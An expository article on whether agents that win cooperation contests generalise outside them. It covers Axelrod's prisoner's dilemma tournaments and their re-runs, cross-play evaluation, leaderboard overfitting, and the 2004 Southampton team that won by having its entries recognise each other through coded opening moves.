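# Do agents that win cooperation contests cooperate well outside them?

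## What it means for a contest entry to generalise

A cooperation contest is a public competition in which people submit computer programs, called agents, to play games with one another. The organisers rank the agents by the points they collect. Unlike in chess or poker, both players can do well at once, so an agent gains nothing merely by finishing ahead of its partner. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known early contests around 1980, with short hand-written programs. Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit, have sponsored recent ones for neural networks and language models. A team's entry can be one agent or a group of them.

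Organisers want a high rank to indicate that an agent will also cooperate well outside the contest. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), a report on a 2023 competition, gives a working definition of this quality, which it calls cooperative intelligence. An agent has it to the extent that it can get what it wants while also raising social welfare, measured as the total that all the players earn, across many environments and with many other agents. A contest can test only a handful of each, so an entry may score well because it cooperates well in general or because it suits that handful. An entry generalises if it and its partners still do well when the environments and other agents change.

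### The prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat

Most of these contests use mixed-motive games, in which players gain from cooperating but each also has a reason to act selfishly. Villagers sharing a pasture play such a game, as do two firms negotiating a price that would suit both. The simplest version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward, R = 3. If both defect, each earns the punishment, P = 1. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator earns the "sucker's payoff", S = 0. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) describe these values as the most common in the literature.

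Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The usual definition also requires that 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the standard values, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 they get by cooperating.

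Contests repeat the game, often for a couple of hundred rounds, so that each choice can depend on what the partner did before. The most famous rule for the repeated game, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 every round. Against a partner who always defects, tit for tat loses the first round, and then both players earn 1 a round. Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, but Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that its success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the exact payoffs.

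### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's self-play score is what it earns with copies of itself or with the agents it trained alongside. Its cross-play score is what it earns with agents built separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the standard way of comparing the two. A researcher runs one training method several times from different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), pairs every resulting agent with every other, and enters the scores in a square grid, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. If the average self-play score is much higher than the average cross-play score, the agents have been relying on arbitrary conventions, like driving on the left, which fail with partners who learned different ones.

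Cross-play of this sort is easy to run, and Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed it as a stand-in for play with humans. Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents from different seeds differ as much as agents from different programmers. They wrote 22 versions of one training program, differing in details of the code, and trained eight agents with each. They dropped the 11 versions whose agents played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 for agents from the same version and 4.85 for agents from different versions, with no detectable difference.

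That is reassuring for one training method in one game, but contest entrants don't agree on a training method beforehand. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses a separate term, ad hoc teamplay, for cooperating with partners trained by different learning methods, which is much closer to what happens in a contest.

In the game that Wolski and colleagues used, both players receive the same reward, so bad cross-play can only come from misunderstanding or incompetence. But in a mixed-motive game, an agent can read its partner correctly and exploit it. The agent's cross-play score may then be higher than its self-play score, and only the partner's score will show the damage.

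### Four tests, roughly in order of difficulty

The mildest test of a contest result is to rerun the contest with new random seeds and change nothing else, which shows how much the result depended on luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran that tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs, and tit for tat came first in about 63% of the runs. An entry that fails this test was never clearly the best, even in its own contest.

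The next test of generalisation uses new scenarios of a known kind. A substrate is the game world and its rules without any players, and a scenario is a substrate together with a particular set of partners and a number of players of each kind. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia contest, in which language-model agents negotiated and made plans in text. The organisers kept five substrates and varied the time, the place and the number of players. One substrate was a fruit market with two to four merchants. An entry polished on haggling between two merchants might do badly with four, so this kind of test can catch entries that depend too heavily on the details of the scenarios they were developed on.

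New partners are harder to prepare for, because the entry's builders cannot list all the ways a stranger might behave. Failure here can mean that the entry relied on a convention its old partners shared or exploited a weakness they had. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes a suite of game worlds for learning agents, isolates this test by assuming that agents already know the game world and introducing unfamiliar individuals. Failures are common. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that existing methods yield brittle agents that fail with new partners, and proposes training agents to withstand deviations in a partner's behaviour.

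No entry could pass this test against every conceivable partner. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching strategy alone. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) points out that for every such equilibrium of the repeated game, some sequence of newcomers would destabilise it. A claim that an entry cooperates well with new partners therefore needs to specify which partners.

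Finally, one can change the game or its rules. A small change is enough to hurt tit for tat. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies that in the round after, and their payoffs alternate between 5 and 0 until another accident breaks the pattern. Each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Such a failure shows that the rule suited only the conditions of the original contest. Glynatsi and colleagues ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments, with and without such accidents and with fixed or random match lengths, and found no single strategy that did well in all of them.

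The order of difficulty is only rough, and passing one test doesn't mean an agent will pass another. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) shows this in a foraging game, using separate sets of goal locations and partners that the agents had not met in training. Agents trained in self-play failed when the goals moved, as did agents trained with a population of self-play partners. Agents trained across many environments coped with moved goals but lost points with unfamiliar partners. Only a method that varied both environments and partners in training worked under both changes.

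### Why a score falls after a contest

An entry can do worse in a re-run, a later evaluation in which the original entries play again, for three reasons. Its builders may have fitted it to the original contest, so that part of its score disappears on a fresh test. This is called leaderboard overfitting. The new test may also be harder, or the entry may have been lucky the first time.

Image recognition supplies a useful way of laying this out. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a drop in performance into three parts. They worked with error rates. In terms of scores, let A be the score on the old test and μ the average that the same entry would earn over an endless supply of fresh scenarios of the old kind. Let A′ and μ′ be the corresponding figures for the new test. Then

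A − A′ = (A − μ) + (μ − μ′) + (μ′ − A′).

The first bracket is how much the entry benefited from the particular scenarios it met, through fitting or luck. The middle bracket is the difference between the two kinds of test. The last bracket is luck on the new test, which is equally random for famous and obscure entries.

Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. Researchers had tuned their models on the old pictures for a decade, but if overfitting had caused the drop, the later models' advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures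 were slightly harder.

A stable order is good evidence, but it can hide overfitting that all the entries share. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose the training settings by looking at the test scores, which textbooks forbid. The scores rose, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons they set out in detail, the rise was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings barely moved because every model had received the same help. A stable order is still evidence against unequal overfitting, which is the worry in a contest where one team tunes for months and another submits once.

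If several entries are about equally good, the top one probably ranks first partly because the scenarios happened to suit it, and its score overstates its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and keeping the test secret does not prevent it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on public leaderboards for language models. On one with 173 entries and 500 programming tasks, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' 79.2%, and they could not cleanly separate the top 13 entries. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many, and the Concordia contest had only 14 held-out scenarios.

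What would tell the three apart? The size of the drop can't do it alone, since all of them produce one. Comparing entries does better:

- A harder test pulls everyone down, including simple baselines that nobody tuned, and mostly preserves the order.
- With overfitting, the entries that their builders tuned most lose the most and slide past the others.
- Luck leaves a scatter in which top entries slip back, bottom ones rise and near neighbours swap places, and repeated runs with new seeds make it fade.

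Partners' payoffs are a different sort of evidence because they bear on how an entry got its points. Researchers can also collect them during the original contest, without a re-run.

Actual contests seldom supply all of this. Several Concordia participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to particular scenarios. That may well be right, but the final evaluation also included the other leading entries and some partners not inclined to cooperate, so a harder test could have produced the same drop.

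### An entry that wins with one crowd and loses with another

An invented example shows why partners' payoffs matter. Agent H cooperates with its own copies and defects on everyone else. Agent R plays tit for tat (R stands for "reciprocate", not the payoff R). Tournament rules commonly prevent players from identifying opponents by a label, as in the tournament that *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017) describes. H would therefore have to recognise its copies by their behaviour, perhaps by an unusual pattern of opening moves. This takes a few rounds, which hardly matter in a long match.

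In self-play, H settles at 3 a round and R earns 3 a round. Anyone who tested them only with their own copies would call both excellent cooperators.

Now let each of them play a crowd of outsiders. A share p of the crowd always cooperates, whatever happens to it. The rest play tit for tat. H earns 5 a round from the unconditional cooperators. From a reciprocator it takes 5 once and then 1 a round for the remainder of the match, which over 200 rounds comes to 1.02 a round. In the long run its average is

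5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

R earns 3 from everybody, because neither kind of outsider defects first. H earns more than R when 1 + 4p exceeds 3, which happens when more than half of the crowd cooperates unconditionally.

| Share of unconditional cooperators | H earns | R earns | Outsiders earn, on average, from H | Outsiders earn from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| p = 0.3 | 2.2 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 |

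H wins the contest when p is 0.6 but loses when p is 0.3, and by a wider margin than it won by. H is the same in both contests, and the test has not become harder in general, since R earns 3 both times. Luck doesn't explain the difference either, because H would keep winning the first contest however often it was re-run with new seeds. H would also still win if matches lasted 300 rounds instead of 200, and the problem appears only with new partners.

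H's loss appears in the middle bracket of the equation above, which covers a change in the kind of test. That bracket is large for H and zero for R. H's score reflected its fit to the mix of partners, though its builder need not have known the mix or tuned anything to it. If a hundred teams each submit a different rule, a ranking with p at 0.6 will favour rules like H over rules like R, whether or not anybody planned it.

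The last two columns of the table show that H cooperates poorly. An unconditional cooperator gets 0 points a round against H and 3 against R. Even in the contest that H wins, H and an average outsider make a combined 3.8 points a round, compared with 6 for R and an outsider. By Trivedi and colleagues' definition, which includes social welfare, H is the worse cooperator in both contests, but a leaderboard based only on each entry's own points ranks it first in one of them.

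Real contests have more than two kinds of partner, and their organisers know about agents like H, which may be enough to keep such agents from winning. If a contest draws its games and partners widely, an entry that exploits one kind of partner may lose more with the others than it gains, and the top entries will be robust cooperators. They should then keep their ranks with unfamiliar partners and under altered rules, and those partners should do well too. Alternatively, contests may select whatever fits their particular scenarios, as the crowd at p = 0.6 selects H. Those winners should fall in the rankings when the partners change, while simpler entries keep their places, and the winners' partners should have earned little even in the original contest.

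## Axelrod's tournaments of 1980 and their re-runs

Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments. Researchers have re-run and re-analysed them for decades, with new seeds, unfamiliar opponents and altered rules. The second win is much more robust than the first, but neither holds under all of these conditions.

### The first tournament

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. In a round robin, each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, a program that cooperated half the time. Matches lasted exactly 200 moves, and he ran the whole tournament five times to make the scores more stable. He ranked the programs by their average points per match. Each program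 in a match gets 600 points if both cooperate throughout and 200 if both defect throughout.

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, the shortest program, which won with an average of 504.5 points. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.4. Axelrod had already sent most of the other entrants a report of a preliminary tournament in which tit for tat came second. Many of them tried to improve on it, but their versions did worse.

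Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. The eight nice entries took the top eight places. The lowest of them averaged 472 points, against 401 for the best of the other entries.

Nice programs got about 600 points from one another, so their order depended on their scores against the other programs, largely two that Axelrod called kingmakers. The more important one was DOWNING. It tracked how often its partner cooperated after DOWNING had cooperated and after it had defected, then chose whatever would score best in the long run. It initially assumed that its partner's moves did not depend on its own, so it opened with two defections. Tit for tat's replies led it back to cooperation, and tit for tat scored 597 points against it. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry scored 601, and the other six nice entries scored between 158 and 309.

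That match-up decided the tournament. Without DOWNING's column in Axelrod's published score table, an entry by the psychologist Rudy Nydegger wins with an average of 509 points, ahead of tit for tat's 498.

Axelrod also found at least three rules that would have beaten tit for tat if someone had entered them. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Axelrod had mailed it to entrants as a sample program to show them the format. Another, a version of DOWNING with a more optimistic starting assumption, would have averaged 542 points. Axelrod concluded that a single tournament could not settle the question, and organised a second.

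### Later analyses of the first tournament

The code for the first tournament is lost, so nobody can re-run it exactly. In 2015 Vincent Knight started the Axelrod-Python library, an open-source collection of strategies with software for running tournaments, and asked Axelrod for the original programs. Knight and colleagues report that Axelrod replied, "I don't have the first round."

Knight (2019), in *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament*, rebuilt the entries from their written descriptions and repeated the tournament 500 times. Tit for tat came eighth, and an entry by the political scientist Bernard Grofman, originally fourth, won. But the same eight nice entries filled the top eight places as in 1980, with similar scores. The rebuilt programs may differ from the originals, since Axelrod's paper describes some of them loosely, and his five repetitions may have been too few to give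 a reliable ranking. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against tit for tat's win, but better evidence for niceness, since nice entries took the top places even in an imperfect copy of the field.

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing code by reusing the published scores in a new format. The 15 programs, including RANDOM, were split into three groups of five, each group played a round robin, and the three group winners played another as a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42.1% of the time, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30.0%. The entry Rapoport himself had submitted with William Stein, which came sixth in the original tournament, won 24.8%. When only the eight nice programs played one another, tit for tat tied for last.

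The format clearly mattered, but the score table also shows how the new winners won. Against tit for tat, Stein and Rapoport's entry earned 600 points and tit for tat earned 595. Those totals fit 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 594 points to each, followed by a round in which only the entry defected, earning 5 points to tit for tat's 0, and a round in which both defected and earned 1 point each. The entry could defect on the last two moves because Stein and Rapoport knew that matches ended after 200. Tideman and Chieruzzi's scores show the same pattern. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, Stein and Rapoport's entry beat tit for tat and Nydegger's entry by no more than a point.

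When such margins decide a tournament, its results are weak evidence of who cooperates best. The second tournament kept the match length secret, so entrants could not plan to defect in the last round. This part of the criticism therefore applies mainly to contests with a known last round.

Rapoport and colleagues also re-ranked the programs by the number of matches they won, as in a chess tournament. Tit for tat came last with no wins. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it finishes every match either level or 5 points behind. The correlation between the rankings by points and by wins was close to zero (−0.10).

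This criterion seems to me the wrong one for a mixed-motive game, or at least for anyone who wants to find good cooperators.

A program that always defects never loses a match. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies in which this program typically beat about 162 of its 175 opponents. None of the 15 highest scorers in the tournament was among the 15 strategies with the most wins.

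Rapoport and colleagues' point about payoffs is harder to dismiss. Infinitely many sets of payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, and Axelrod used only one. In earlier experiments with seven versions of the game, people cooperated between 27% and 77% of the time, depending on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues also cite simulations in which different payoffs produced different winners. They conjecture that tit for tat might lose if a single defection could wipe out the gains from a long run of cooperation, but they did not run that tournament. The large re-runs on the Axelrod-Python library don't settle the question either, because they use the standard payoffs.

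### The second tournament

For the second round, Axelrod advertised in magazines for users of small computers and received 62 entries from six countries, which RANDOM brought to 63. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that the entrants could use the lessons of the first round. They all had a detailed report on it, including the strategies that would have beaten tit for tat, and knew that the others had it too. Anyone could submit any program, even one written by someone else, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat.

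Axelrod told entrants that a match had a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move. In practice he drew five match lengths at random and used the same five for every pair. They averaged 151 moves, so two players who always cooperated would each average 453 points. Tit for tat won with 434.73, Danny Champion's entry came second with 433.88, and Otto Borufsen's came third with 431.77.

The rules that had looked better than tit for tat against the first tournament's entries did badly against the new ones. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which came 24th. Two people entered the revised DOWNING, and both finished in the bottom half. One reason was a program called TESTER, which defected on the first move to test its partner's response. If its partner ever defected, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise, it eventually defected every other move. TESTER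 never defected twice in a row against tit for two tats, which therefore kept cooperating and was exploited.

TESTER came only 46th in the second round. According to Axelrod, some entrants had learned from the first round to be forgiving, while others had learned to exploit forgiving rules, and the exploiters hurt the forgiving rules without doing well themselves. Entrants had the full results of the first round, but choosing the best rule against those earlier opponents was still a mistake.

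Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Being nice kept it out of needless conflict. It answered every defection immediately, which discouraged programs like TESTER, and it returned to cooperating as soon as its partner did. He called it clear because partners could easily recognise the rule and see that exploiting it would not benefit them.

The evidence is strongest for niceness, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the final score. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom 15. Clarity, by contrast, can help only if the partner's program responds to the other program's moves. Some entrants had probably expected tit for tat and designed their programs to get on with it, and Axelrod acknowledged that this might explain part of its success. Tit for tat's own author had not fitted it to the field.

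### Axelrod's reweighted fields

Axelrod did check whether a different mix of opponents would have produced a different winner. He first found that a program's scores against just five of the entries predicted its overall average very well, accounting for 96% of the variance. If S₆ is a program's score against the entry that came sixth, and so on, its predicted average is

T = 120.0 + 0.202 S₆ + 0.198 S₃₀ + 0.110 S₃₅ + 0.072 S₄₆ + 0.086 S₂₇.

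Axelrod treated each of the five strategies as representing a larger constituency of opponents, and whatever the formula failed to predict as a sixth constituency. He then calculated the results of six hypothetical tournaments, each with one constituency enlarged to five times its real size. Tit for tat won five of them and came second in the other, which Axelrod called a very strong result.

The result from the six variants is weaker than it sounds, because two of them could hardly have had a different winner. Tit for tat and every other nice program scored 453 against the sixth-placed entry, and no program scored more, so multiplying that entry's constituency could not remove tit for tat's lead. Multiplying the constituency of the 35th-placed entry was also unlikely to change the winner, since only one program did better than tit for tat against it, by less than a point.

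Tit for tat lost the variant that multiplied the constituency of the entry in 30th place by five. That entry built a simple statistical model of its partner and was slow to detect a partner that cooperated at first and exploited it later, as Robert Leyland's entry did. Leyland's entry had come 49th in the real tournament, about 50 points behind tit for tat, but it scored 90 points more than tit for tat did against the 30th-place entry. With a weight of 0.198, four extra shares of that advantage are worth about 71 points, enough to put Leyland's entry first. Like the invented agent H, it could win with a suitable mix of opponents.

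Axelrod also simulated 1,000 generations of future tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. Tit for tat led throughout. Paul Harrington's entry, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice, gained ground for about 200 generations and then died out along with the programs it exploited. This is a good argument against exploitation as a long-term strategy, at least where unsuccessful programs disappear. But the simulation, like the reweighting, used only the 63 programs Axelrod already had.

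### The 2025 reproduction

The University of Michigan still hosts the Fortran code of the second tournament's entries, though not the final code that ran the tournament. Knight and colleagues made the programs compile on modern computers and connected them to the Axelrod-Python library, so they could call the original functions instead of rewriting them. Axelrod listed only four of his five match lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308), but the reported average of 151 implies that the fifth was 156.

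In the 25,000 re-runs that followed, tit for tat won about 63% of the time, Borufsen's entry (k42r in the code) won about 31%, and seven other entries won the rest. With a different random seed, k42r could well have won the original tournament and become the famous strategy. It is a more elaborate relative of tit for tat that can break out of runs of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves, it checks whether its partner looks random or hostile and, if so, switches to defecting.

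The ranking stayed close to the original. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, but usually by no more than three places, and the bottom of the table hardly changed. The exception near the top was Champion's entry, which fell from second to 12th.

The scores don't fit the obvious explanation, luck. Tit for tat averaged 2.879 points a move in 1980 (dividing the 1980 scores by 151 moves) and 2.878 in the re-runs. K42r averaged 2.859 in 1980 and 2.861 in the re-runs. Champion's entry fell from 2.873 to 2.791, and it finished ahead of its new rivals for second and third place in only one of the 25,000 runs.

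Knight and colleagues found a bug in Champion's code. The program counted how often its partner had cooperated but did not reset the count at the start of a match, so a total could carry over from one partner to the next. They fixed the bug before the re-runs but could not establish whether it had affected the 1980 result, and they suggest that Axelrod may have run a modified version of the program. Champion's fall from second to 12th is therefore poor evidence that its idea failed to generalise, because the two results may come from different versions of the program.

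### Adding one to four newcomers

Re-running a tournament with new random seeds tests only how much the result depended on luck. To test the effect of new opponents, Knight and colleagues used 209 strategies in the library that had not been in Axelrod's tournament. They added every possible set of one, two, three or four of these to the original field, which came to nearly 79 million tournaments. To make this feasible, they played all the matches beforehand, with 250 repetitions at each match length, and assembled the tournaments from the results.

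| Newcomers added | Tit for tat wins | k42r wins | Another original entry wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The 84.7% in the first row means that tit for tat stayed in first place with 177 of the 209 possible newcomers. With 31 of the others the winner was k42r, and with the remaining one it was another entry. This doesn't show that an extra opponent helps tit for tat, even though it won only 63% of the plain re-runs. Those re-runs kept the same field and let the luck vary, whereas here the field varied and the repetitions had averaged out most of the luck. The recovery with four newcomers is odd, and I would not draw any conclusions from it.

 

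The table shows that newcomers almost never won when added to the original field, even though the library contains much stronger programs than most of Axelrod's entrants could have written. This is the best reply to the charge that tit for tat owed its second win to a lucky set of opponents. It doesn't answer Rapoport and colleagues' objections to the format and payoffs, which the re-runs left unchanged. Four newcomers also make up only 6% of a field of 67, so nearly all the opponents were still Axelrod's original entrants.

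Programs in that field cooperated on 75% of moves, and Knight and colleagues conclude that the field suited tit for tat especially well, partly because many entrants had written their programs with tit for tat in mind. When they added all the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, tit for tat fell to fourth. K42r came second, and first and third place went to rules that sometimes leave a defection unpunished, which tit for tat never does.

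### Noise

Axelrod's programs always made the move they had chosen. In a noisy tournament, a move occasionally flips by accident. Once an error has set two tit-for-tat players alternating, the next one may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to leave them both defecting. In a long enough match they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, and each averages

(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

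points a move, however rare the errors are. With an error rate of 1% and a match of 151 moves, they don't get all the way there, but they average about 2.5 instead of 3.

When Knight and colleagues re-ran the second tournament with 1% noise, several entries from the middle of the table moved to the top. k42r came tenth, and tit for tat finished lower still. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average, while tit for tat cooperated 70% of the time.

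Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is "not entirely fair". Many entrants would probably have built in error correction or more forgiveness if Axelrod had announced noise in the rules, so the noisy ranking doesn't show who would have won a noisy contest in 1980. That is a fair defence of the entrants, but a weaker one of tit for tat, which became famous as a rule for cooperating in general. Accidents and misunderstandings are common outside tournaments, and a rule that copes with them only after its author has rewritten it has not generalised to them.

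Some of the 1980 entries coped with noise without such rewriting. In a much larger tournament that included the library's strategies, the best of them came 16th without noise, fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that some authors had made their programs more complex than the noiseless original contest required, and that the extra complexity became useful when noise was added.

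### Larger fields and trained strategies

That larger tournament combined the 63 originals with the 209 from the library, for 272 strategies in all. The best original entry, k42r, came 16th. Machine learning produced 11 of the 15 strategies above it.

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how these strategies were trained. The most successful, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, is a table with 64 rows. Each row gives the next move for one combination of the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two moves and the program's own last two moves. To fill in such a table, the training software typically started with 40 candidates and had each of them play the library's strategies many times. It kept the ten that scored best, made altered copies of them, and repeated this for 500 generations. Other trained strategies used small neural networks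 or other kinds of program, but they too were usually trained to score as many points as possible against the library.

In 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 of the library's strategies, the top 11 by median score were all trained in this way. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 never finished below eighth, and tit for tat never won. But the trained strategies had trained against some of the same opponents, so the tournament was partly a test on the training set. The results show that the training worked, but they are much weaker evidence of how the strategies would do against unfamiliar opponents.

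Two kinds of program also did slightly better in the noiseless tournament when they had been trained without noise. One, a machine with 16 internal states, averaged 2.952 points a move when trained without noise and 2.919 when trained with it. The other, a small neural network, showed a similar gap. Chance in the training could account for some of these differences, but both are in the direction one would expect if training fits a strategy to its conditions.

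*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), a preprint of the 195-strategy study, varied the field much more. Each of its 45,686 tournaments used 3 to 195 strategies chosen at random from the library. To compare fields of different sizes, Glynatsi and Knight divided a strategy's rank, counting the winner as 0, by the number of its opponents, so first place scored 0 and last place scored 1. Tit for tat's best median score was 0.34, in the standard tournaments without noise or random endings. That would be about 22nd place in a field the size of Axelrod's second tournament.

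Ten of the top 15 strategies in the standard tournaments were trained, and Glynatsi and Knight say they expected this because of the training. The random selections showed that the trained strategies didn't depend on one particular mix of opponents, but every opponent still came from the library. Another strategy in the top 15, DoubleCrosser, defected in the last two rounds and did poorly in tournaments with noise or no announced length.

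The preprint's results for noise need some care because it drew the error rate at random from 0 to 100%, and at the upper end a strategy does the opposite of what its author intended. The published version, by Glynatsi and colleagues, gives the total as 45,600 tournaments and restricts its main noisy results to error rates of at most 10%. This changes the top of the noisy ranking considerably, and DBS, a strategy designed for noise, comes first. Previous tournament winners no longer appear among the leaders when the field is large enough. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the designers of these strategies had trained or tested them against too narrow a range of opponents.

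Some evidence suggests that the trained strategies can do well against opponents from outside the library. In the tournament without Axelrod's original entries, they took all of the top ten places. When Knight and colleagues added the 63 Fortran programs, they kept eight of the ten, and EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 stayed first. The library already contained Python versions of some of those programs, so not all of them were new. Even so, strategies fitted only to their training opponents should have fallen further.

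A high score doesn't show that a strategy is a good cooperator. Tit for tat never scores more than its partner in a match. The trained strategies don't defect first, and they cooperate with other strong strategies, but they exploit weaker ones. In the 272-strategy tournament, the trained strategy EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 cooperated on 76% of its moves and earned 2.80 points a move, while k42r cooperated on 82% and earned 2.74. Some of EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2's lead probably came from exploiting weaker partners.

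## The 2004 tournament won by entries that recognised each other

Axelrod let each entrant submit one program. In 2004 the computer scientist Graham Kendall and two colleagues dropped that limit in a tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. A team from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs that could recognise one another, and its programs took the top three places.

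The tournament had 223 entries, according to Grossman's news report for Wired, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004), and *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who competed in the tournament. Glynatsi and Knight give 233, which is probably a misprint. The more important disagreement is over the size of the Southampton group. Grossman reported 60 programs, and Glynatsi and Knight repeat that figure. But the team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), describes four teams of 28, or 112 programs, and Slany and Kienreich also counted 112 in the results. Southampton therefore probably supplied just over half of the entries rather than about a quarter.

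In the league that followed Axelrod's rules, the winner scored 117,057 points, 16% more than GRIM, the best program from outside Southampton. GRIM cooperates until its partner first defects, and then always defects. Slany and Kienreich attribute its high place to the Southampton programs, most of which defected against every outsider. Against such partners, a program that stops cooperating after one defection loses less than one that keeps trying to restore cooperation. The Southampton programs therefore changed the order of the other entries as well as taking the top places.

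### Signals and roles

The programs could communicate only through their moves. Each Southampton program opened every match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections, whatever its partner did, and compared the partner's opening with the sequences stored in its code. One program in each team was the beneficiary and the others were its helpers. (Rogers and colleagues call them the team leader and the ordinary members.) The two roles had different openings, and the rest of the match depended on who had met whom:

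- A helper that met its beneficiary cooperated for the rest of the match while the beneficiary defected, so the beneficiary earned 5 points a move and the helper 0.
- Two helpers cooperated with each other and earned 3 each.
- A helper that met an outsider defected for the rest of the match, which left the outsider with at most 1 point a move.
- A beneficiary that met an outsider cooperated twice and then, in the version that won, played tit for tat.

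An outsider might open with one of the team's sequences by chance. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006) report in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* that they tested every possible sequence against 18 well-known strategies and kept the two that best separated teammates from strangers. The programs also continued checking after the opening. If a helper had identified its partner as another helper but the partner then kept defecting, the helper switched to defecting too.

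### Reading the signal through noise

Another league flipped some moves at random, and the Southampton team planned for one error in every ten moves. Two programs recognise each other only if no move in either opening is flipped, which has probability 0.9²ᴸ for openings of L moves. Openings of about seven moves had worked best without noise, but with it, two teammates using seven moves would recognise each other only 23% of the time. Three moves raise this to 53%, but the team needs two of the eight possible three-move sequences as signals, so a quarter of random openings would match one.

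The team solved this with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable lines. The 2004 entries used a Hamming code, which turns a four-move word into a seven-move sequence. Any two valid sequences differ in at least three places. If one move flips, the result is still closer to the original sequence than to any other valid one, so the partner can work out what it should have been. One program's opening is readable with probability

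0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.85,

and both openings are readable with probability 0.85², or about 72%. For a second contest in 2005, the team switched to a code that spreads a five-move word over 15 moves and survives three errors. This raised recognition to 89%, and 15 moves cost little in a match of 200.

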